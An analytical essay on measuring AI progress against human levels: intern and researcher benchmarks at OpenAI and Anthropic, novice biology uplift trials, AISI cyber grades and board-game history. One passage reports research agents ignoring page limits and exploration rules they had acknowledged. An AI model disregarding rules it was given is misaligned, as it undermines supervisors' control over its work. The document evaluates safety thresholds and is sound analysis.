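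OpenAI's definition also covers tasks that take a few days, but the longest tasks with a reported result in the text of its post take four to eight hours. Success on those doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. If agents completed 80% of six-hour tasks and their risk of failure per hour were constant, they would complete 41% of 24-hour tasks, which take three working days. Under the flatter curve that METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, they would complete 64%. Either rate might satisfy OpenAI's definition, which doesn't specify a minimum success rate.

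### The case for OpenAI's claim

Fortune (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". OpenAI didn't measure any interns, so those metrics can't show whether the system is better or worse than a student on a summer placement.

The claim still has a good deal in its favour, including more detail than most claims about human-level performance provide. OpenAI named the goal and the date 11 months in advance, so it couldn't have picked a flattering label after seeing a good result. It also published findings that don't help its case, such as the intervention rate. It points out that computing power grew along with the number of experiments, calls its measurements preliminary, and says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the figures it gives.

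Independent evidence also makes the claim about longer tasks plausible. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was at least two working days, and OpenAI's best models probably have a similar or longer one. However, METR's tasks are tidier than a research project.

OpenAI's figures support the claim that its researchers use agents throughout the day and that the agents complete well-defined tasks of up to a working day, often with help. This is narrower than the claim OpenAI made. Its claim would have been easier to check without the word "intern", though it would have got less attention.

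### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic used a similar job title as a warning sign instead of a goal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. In 2025, the policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

"Remotely" limits the job to work done through a computer, but "fully automate" makes Anthropic's standard much higher than OpenAI's. A system that did nine tenths of the job and left the rest to a colleague could be an intern by OpenAI's definition but would not yet be an entry-level researcher by Anthropic's. The companies' incentives also differ, because an easy standard helps a company that wants to announce a success, while a hard one helps a company that wants to show its model is safe.

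By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for this kind of ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey.

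The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%, though a 45% chance would alarm most people who worry about this risk. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found anyone who misread the question in the other direction.

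The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of risk. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubts that people are good at judging how AI affects their own work. A later study points the same way. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls at the company, some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Both could be true, because a researcher can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for an experiment to finish. But anyone who took the polls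 as a measure of the company's progress would have been badly misled. (Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published study, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.)

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't ask for any redactions.

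The job title had already become less important. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". The comparison with an entry-level researcher was now part of the evidence for that claim, because a model that couldn't replace even a beginner couldn't automate the whole field.

That inference is reasonable, but METR objects that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation, for instance if AI systems ran and analysed all the experiments while people decided what to study. Such a system might never replace a beginner, because it lacks a beginner's judgment, but it could still make senior staff several times as productive.

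### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to record who does the work. It uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

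Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

Level 3 is close to OpenAI's description of an intern, and level 4 is more like a junior researcher trusted with a whole task. By that reading, Anthropic's claim for Claude is at least as strong as OpenAI's claim for its own system. But the scale describes how people and AI divide the work, not how well the AI does its part. If a manager handed a whole project to a poor intern, the project would be at level 4 even if the intern did it badly.

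The share can also rise because AI creates additional work. Suppose Claude leads one of a company's 100 tasks. If the company adds 34 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, and Claude leads all of them, its share rises to 35 of 134, or 26%. People would still be doing the other 99 tasks as before. How much this matters depends on how the index weights large and small tasks.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Those models may share the blind spots of the model they are rating or judge its work too favourably. The records also show some kinds of work better than others, so an hour spent thinking about why an experiment failed may not appear at all. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports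 that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Having them re-rate a random sample of tasks by hand would be a good check on the index.

The index still has the advantage of being based on work that has already happened, while staff answering the survey had to predict what a model might do in three months. It can also be repeated in the same way every month, so its trend may be more reliable than any single figure.

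A company that has artificial junior researchers shouldn't need as many human ones, but junior hiring can also fall for other reasons. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company was also growing and reorganising at the time, and it says it now looks for people who can work independently and make decisions. As iXBT points out, the study can't show that AI was the only cause.

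### OpenAI's mid-career engineer

OpenAI's safety threshold for research ability is separate from the intern goal. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect, measured against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

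This is a claim about uplift, so a system doesn't have to resemble an engineer if it helps as much as one would. It could meet the threshold by being extremely fast at a few things, even if it never got to know its colleagues or noticed a flawed plan. The fixed starting year is also sensible, because researchers who use agents every day may no longer know how well they would work without them.

Applying the threshold literally, though, requires knowing how much a mid-career engineer adds. A company could find out by assigning engineers to some researchers and not others, and comparing the researchers' output a few months later. OpenAI's post on the research intern reports no such comparison. Its figures on code and experiments show that researchers are doing more, but not how that increase compares with what a human assistant would have added.

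### Giving agents an unpublished research question

Agents have done well against people on research tasks with a score that a computer can check. In one experiment at Anthropic, the task was to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in a week, while a team of nine Claude agents closed 97%. The experiment compares agents directly with people, but it included only two people, and agents do best when they can try hundreds of variations and see which scores highest.

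Most research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results. One question was whether developers can control a chatbot's personality traits by altering its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

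Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

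The research was much worse than the engineering. The original authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, often for good reasons, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. David Africa, one of the original authors, said that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

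Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, with similar results. That agent did find better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

The rejections are weak evidence against OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, while these agents worked on open questions with almost no direction. Few interns could write a paper worthy of a top conference in six days either, and nobody gave interns the same task for comparison. The results are much stronger evidence against the idea that these models could replace an independent researcher.

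But some of the failures do matter for an intern, because most supervisors would expect an intern to follow the rules they were given. Both agents exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection. They also ignored rules about how long to explore, even though they had acknowledged them early on.

A supervisor might also have prevented the worst mistakes. Anyone who checked on an agent on the second day could have seen that it was giving up its best ideas too soon and told it to run a bigger experiment. The study can't show how much half an hour of advice a day would have helped, which matters most for a system meant to work under direction.

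The study has other limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues disclose. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team published the reviews and, where it could, the agents' logs, so that others can check its interpretation. It couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better ones.

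### A fair test against real interns

A direct test would give real interns and an AI system the same tasks. The testers should draw these at random from a laboratory's actual list of work, before anyone has tried them, so that nobody can pick tasks that one side is known to be good at. Some tasks should take several days, because OpenAI's definition includes tasks of that length. The interns should be typical of those the laboratory hires, and the testers should report how far the interns are into their placements.

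Interns and AI agents should get the same amount of a supervisor's time, perhaps 30 minutes a day for each task, to use as they like. An intern might save it for one meeting, while an agent might use it for a dozen short questions. Each supervisor should work with both interns and agents, because some supervisors are much better than others. Supervisors will nearly always know whether they are working with an intern or an agent, but keeping all communication in writing would at least prevent interns from getting extra help in casual conversation. Repeating the test with no supervision, and again with two hours a day, would show whether interns or agents depend on it more.

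Unlike the supervisors, the graders can be blind to who did the work. Everyone would hand in code and a short report in the same format, and an editor would remove obvious signs of who wrote them. The graders should decide whether the laboratory could use the result, which matters more than whether it looks professional. Each piece of work needs several graders. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

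The test would be large but affordable. If both sides succeed about 60% of the time, the laboratory would need about 82 tasks on each side to measure the difference between them to within 15 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At three days per task, the human side would occupy 12 interns for roughly four weeks. The test would need to be larger if some interns are much better than others, because several tasks done by the same person would then provide less information than the same number done by different people.

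Four weeks is also long enough to look for learning. If the tasks come from the same project, interns should need less help at the end than at the beginning. The agents could keep notes throughout, and the laboratory could check whether they also need less help over time.

Whether the interns may use AI themselves is harder to settle. Forbidding it gives the cleanest comparison between a person and a system, but working without AI would be odd at an AI company. The best solution is to add a third group, made up of interns who have agents. A manager deciding whether to keep hiring interns would learn most from that group, because anyone she hires will use agents.

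## Using novice and expert levels as safety thresholds

A comparison between people who have an AI system and people who don't can also affect whether a company releases the system. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI says it won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

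Some of these danger levels refer to people. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps novices, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used an entry-level researcher as a threshold for AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. This wording suits security officials, who already consider who could carry out an attack. A minister can picture an amateur doing what once took a trained virologist, but would learn little from a score of 61% on a virology test.

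However, a statement about novices and experts could be answering any of three questions:

1. How does the system score against experts?
2. What can a novice achieve with the system?
3. How much more is that than the novice could have achieved anyway?

Uplift is the difference between novices' success rates with and without a model. If 60% of novices succeed with the model and 55% succeed without it, the uplift is five percentage points. If 10% succeed with it and nobody succeeds without it, the uplift is ten points, even though far fewer novices succeed. A model could also outscore experts on written questions and provide no uplift if novices can't use its answers or could have found them with a search engine.

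### Models and virologists on written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can solve problems that come up in virology experiments. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. A model that reads only text can therefore attempt less than 40% of the questions, and its score shouldn't be compared with a score on the full test.

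A related test from SecureBio covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Its human score comes from experts who each answered a subset of questions specific to them. All the models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%. CWM, an open model, scored about the same as the experts on both tests.

Giving each expert only questions in their specialty sets a high standard, because nobody loses marks for not knowing about a virus they have never studied. But if a model answers every question and each expert answers only some, their average scores cover different questions. Comparing the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered would be fairer, and counting how many experts it outscores would also give its percentile among specialists.

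AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result. On its questions about fixing failed experiments, human experts scored 44%, and the best models scored about 83%, which is almost 90% higher in relative terms. Language models graded the answers, and AISI says it is still working on checking their grading. Even so, results from several tests suggest that leading models are better than most specialists at answering written questions about laboratory work.

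### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that ability helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

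The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial was a good check on whether models with such scores help novices perform better.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

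When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were much too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but these data are also consistent with no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than a planned one.

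The results for growing cells, one of the easier tasks, show why assisted performance and uplift need separate figures. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The uplift was about 13 points, and even that could have been due to chance. A headline could accurately have said that AI-assisted novices usually mastered a skill that normally takes hands-on teaching, but it would not have shown how much the AI helped.

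Hong and colleagues suggest that tests like the Virology Capabilities Test overstate how much AI helps novices, because experts write the questions. An expert knows which details to include and can spot a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask. In the AI group, 40% of people never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

It is less clear whether the novices would have done better by using AI more. In the trial, heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding establishes whether using AI more helps, because someone whose experiment is going well has more reasons to keep asking questions.

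### Writing instructions and carrying them out

AISI found a much larger effect when it asked non-experts to write an experimental plan. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", but odds are the ratio of successes to failures, not the probability of success. A 50% chance of success is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 raises the chance to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as likely. Starting from a 10% chance, the same odds ratio gives 34%, or 3.4 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when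 success is rare without AI.

The same conversion applies to Hong's trial, where AI users were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells but had 1.8 times the odds of success. Comparing the two studies therefore requires converting their results to the same measure.

Part of the difference between them is real, though, because writing a plan is a different task from carrying it out. AISI checked the feasibility of selected plans in a laboratory, but its figure of 4.7 refers to the written plans. A good plan removes one obstacle for a novice, but the trial's low success rates suggest that others remain, at least for people working alone.

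### What the trial says about later models

Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Its upper limit of 2.6 applies to beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, working with the models available that summer. It would be a mistake to cite that limit as evidence that the models of late 2026 provide little uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

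Higher test scores from newer models also don't justify dismissing the trial. The 2025 models already scored higher than experts on some biology benchmarks, yet the trial found no clear improvement in the main outcome. A higher score is some evidence of greater uplift, but the trial shows that we can't infer the size of the uplift from the score.

How far the result generalizes depends on what held the novices back. On one task, models often gave wrong technical answers, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Better models could fix this, and Hong and colleagues cite newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. Manual skill may be harder to teach through a chat window, although models that give good visual guidance could help. People are also getting more practice at using AI.

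The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate tasks, so even those who finished hadn't shown that they could run a whole project. But they had to work alone during fixed hours, whereas a determined group could share the work and take longer. A new trial with current models would be far more useful than further argument about the old one, provided that it had enough participants, or easy enough tasks, for more than a handful of people to finish.

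### How many novices, and compared with what

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is about uplift. As quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it covers a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines "counterfactual" as compared with what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

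The fixed year is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large one without ever crossing the threshold. Hong's internet group is a reasonable stand-in for 2021, since few people had access to a capable chatbot then.

The definition of a novice is looser. OpenAI uses the term for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Half of Hong's participants were from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, and the remaining 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. Only some would clearly count as novices under OpenAI's definition. Including people with less background could lower the measured uplift if they can't follow a model's advice, or raise it if they have more to gain.

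*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the bigger problem that the threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. If a million people have the required background, that is the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million. A company could judge a model that helps one novice in a thousand to be below the threshold, while a government might consider the same model intolerable.

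No trial of ordinary size can rule out a low success rate. Even if nobody in a group of 77 had succeeded, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 participants with no successes. For effects that rare, a company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of the model alone and specialists' opinions.

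Whether an increase is "meaningful" is also a judgment. Suppose that AI raised the success rate on Hong's core tasks from 6.6% to 9.4%, in line with the pooled estimate of 1.42. The change could seem small for a typical novice, even though 42% more people might succeed.

### AISI's grades for hacking tasks

AISI applies labels for human skill levels to tasks rather than to the people a model might help. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four grades and uses a set of 70 tasks.

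| Grade | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The years of experience used to describe these levels differ between publications. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that an expert task requires "up to 10 years", which would be practitioner level in the table.

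Models have improved quickly at every grade. In late 2023, they succeeded on under 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks, and by 2025 the best averaged 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) for the expert result, compared with 2.5 million in its tests at the lower grades. Part of the apparent rise through the grades could therefore come from the higher token limit.

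AISI doesn't use a single success rate to decide when models have reached a given level. In its summary, it says that models "started completing" expert-level tasks in 2025, up from apprentice level in 2023. By that standard, models reached apprentice level in 2023, when they still failed more than nine in ten attempts at apprentice tasks. A reader who expects an apprentice to usually succeed at such tasks would have put the date at least two years later.

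Even the 50% figure doesn't show that models matched apprentices, because the grades describe the tasks and AISI reports no success rate for actual apprentices. If people with two years' experience solved 30% of these tasks in the same conditions, the model would be well ahead of them, but if they solved 80%, it would be well behind.

The value of a 50% success rate also depends on which attempts fail, as with the erratic and specialist accounting systems. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed gains from retrying if the model fails erratically, but not if it always fails the same tasks.

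Real attacks take many steps, so AISI also tests whether models can complete multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview finished one 32-step attack in three out of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

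The individual tasks can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The label "expert" then indicates only a minimum level of skill, because it covers both a model that is as good as an experienced hacker and one that is far better.

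### Cyber thresholds without a human level

OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not mention novices or experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* quotes the High threshold, which covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

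A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

These thresholds are criterion-referenced, meaning they describe what the model does rather than whom it resembles. But applying them still takes a lot of judgment. OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra could attack "many" critical systems, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model. Experts also ran Astra against a hardened browser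 and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

This evidence is impressive, and much closer to real hacking than a quiz would be. Generalizing from two hardened systems to "many" still requires a judgment about how similar other systems are. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI was right not to wait for attacks on dozens of critical systems before taking precautions, because waiting would have meant running the risk that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

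A threshold that counts only what a model can do without people also leaves a gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber threshold for requiring automation, when AI might instead make human hackers vastly more effective. A model that needed a person's guidance at every stage could still turn a mediocre hacker into a dangerous one. The biology threshold would count that kind of help, but the cyber threshold, read literally, might not.

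The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### Many novices or one expert

Human skill levels have a more basic weakness as measures of danger, because software can do things that no person of the same skill can. A human beginner works on one thing at a time and has to sleep, but someone with enough money can run thousands of copies of a beginner-level hacking agent at once.

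On tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. At $6.12 per task, $10,000 would pay for about 1,600 tasks.

Suppose an expert can attack 20 companies in a year and breaks into 90% of them, or 18. An AI agent that succeeds against only 2% of companies would break into 200 if its owner ran it against 10,000. The agent ranks far below the expert on a scale of skill, but it would do more than ten times as much damage if each break-in were equally harmful.

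Copying also makes the danger harder to reverse. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. In AISI's tests, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months before someone can get similar abilities without safeguards.

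But scale doesn't always make up for skill. Copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses, so if one copy can't get past a defence, 10,000 copies may not either. An attacker who wants to break into a particular power station would probably prefer one expert-level system to many mediocre ones. In biology, extra copies can produce more advice but not more laboratories, materials or trained people. The number of copies should therefore matter most for attacks that software can carry out alone against many poorly defended targets.

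OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and partly as increasing the impact of attacks, including by scaling them up. To assess the first part, an evaluator needs to compare what people can do with AI to what they could do before. To assess the second, the evaluator needs to know how much each attempt costs, how many can run at once and how often they succeed against defended targets.

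A safety threshold for biology might specify the novices' background, the share who must succeed, how long they have, and how much better they must do than they could with 2021 tools. A threshold for hacking might specify how many defended systems a model can break into for a fixed sum of money, with and without a person guiding it. Companies and governments would still disagree about where to set the numbers, but they would at least be using the same measures.

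## Deciding whether a milestone marks meaningful progress

An AI system can reach a clearly defined human level in a fair test without anything important having changed. Whether the milestone marks meaningful progress depends on which kind of progress someone wants to know about:

- a real gain in ability, so that the system does something it couldn't do before or does it more reliably;
- a gain in usefulness, which changes what is worth doing, such as which tasks an employer hands over;
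- a gain that predicts later ones.

A system can reach a milestone by becoming worth using without becoming more capable. Suppose an accounting firm sets its milestone as the point when a system can do a certain task for less than the $200 a professional charges. The system succeeds 40% of the time, each attempt costs $60, checking it costs $50, and the professional redoes the failures, so delegating the task costs $230 on average. The developer then cuts the price of an attempt to $2, lowering the average to $172. The system has now reached the milestone, and the firm should start using it. But the system is no more capable than before, and the price cut is no reason to expect it to succeed more often next year.

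If a cheap system's success rate instead rises from 5% to 20%, its ability has really improved, but delegating still costs $212, so the firm should carry on as before. A new training method that raises a tiny experimental model's success rate from 1% to 2% barely improves its ability and is no use to the firm. But if the success rate doubles again each time the developers enlarge the model, the method is a much better guide to the future than the price cut.

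### Why human levels might matter

Employers can start replacing people with AI systems once the systems are about as good as the people, so one might expect economic effects to begin at the human level. A company can also name human-level performance as its standard years ahead, which stops it from choosing a flattering one afterwards.

The claim about substitution is only roughly true. Delegating work to AI can be worthwhile at success rates far below a professional's, and people may still not delegate long after systems have matched them on tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on a scale that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built for models. The scale uses a large table of scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. On technical and scientific tests, the best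 models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists (educated people working outside their field) in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025.

A reader objected that all three groups are clearly still employable. The lab replied that its results cover only closed-ended test questions, on which experts working with limited time scored lower than leading models. Both are right. Once a system matches human translators, an employer who buys a separate piece of work, such as the translation of a manual, may well switch to it. But the test leaves out unclear requests and months-long projects, so an employer who needs someone to handle those has little reason to switch because of it.

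Naming a level in advance is an advantage, but a company can do that with any test score, and human levels can change. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, the program Rybka was rated 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, probably in part because he learned from chess programs. Rybka's rating was higher than both. However, a program rated 2860 would have been better than any human in 2006 but not in 2014.

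### Why they might not

One argument against treating human levels as meaningful milestones is that ability grows continuously, so nothing special happens when a system reaches one. Chess supports this. Programs went from about 800 points, a beginner's rating, in 1957 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. These rates are rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source and programs now earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Still, progress doesn't appear to have sped up or slowed down much around the human record.

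Gradual growth can still raise a system's success rate on a particular task fairly quickly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentions evidence from METR that language models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to estimate the speed roughly. If later models' curves have the same slope, each doubling of the time horizon raises the odds of success on any given task by half, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 11 doublings. That would take a little over six years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), or about three and a half years if it doubles every four months. At either rate, the change would happen over years, not on the day someone announces human-level performance.

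Another objection, which is correct, is that the human level depends on which group is tested. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert averages from different samples, 81.2% and 69.7%. A model that scores 75% would beat the second but not the first. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the lab's "skilled generalist" is a single computer science PhD student who scored 40%. This is a reason to name the group and choose it to suit the decision, as an employer would, and a comparison made that way still has value.

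The objection that I'd expect to matter most in practice would be about training.

Once a company has named a target, it can train its systems on similar tasks, and the score may then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This makes such tasks "natural targets for reinforcement learning", a form of training that rewards success, so progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A milestone in competition mathematics can therefore reflect a real gain in ability but be a poor predictor of progress in fields such as management.

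### From beginner to champion

If a milestone is supposed to predict later gains, it helps to know how long systems have taken to go from beginner to champion level. AI Impacts estimated this for three board games and for image classification.

| | Reached beginner level | Reached or passed the best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
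| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are less certain than they look. For draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes most of its data from Wikipedia and describes that data as somewhat unreliable. The end date is the year the world champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from a match against the program Chinook because he had cancer. They had drawn six games, and Chinook never beat him. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. The first Go program dates from 1968, and some program may have reached beginner level long before 1987.

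Image classification is the exception, and its human levels rest on the weakest evidence of the four. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system gets five guesses at each label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, the researchers and their friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with a median of 81%. The system that passed beginner level in 2012 scored 84.7%, above the median but below the best of the five. If AI Impacts had used the best scorer as its beginner, the crossing would have taken less than three years.

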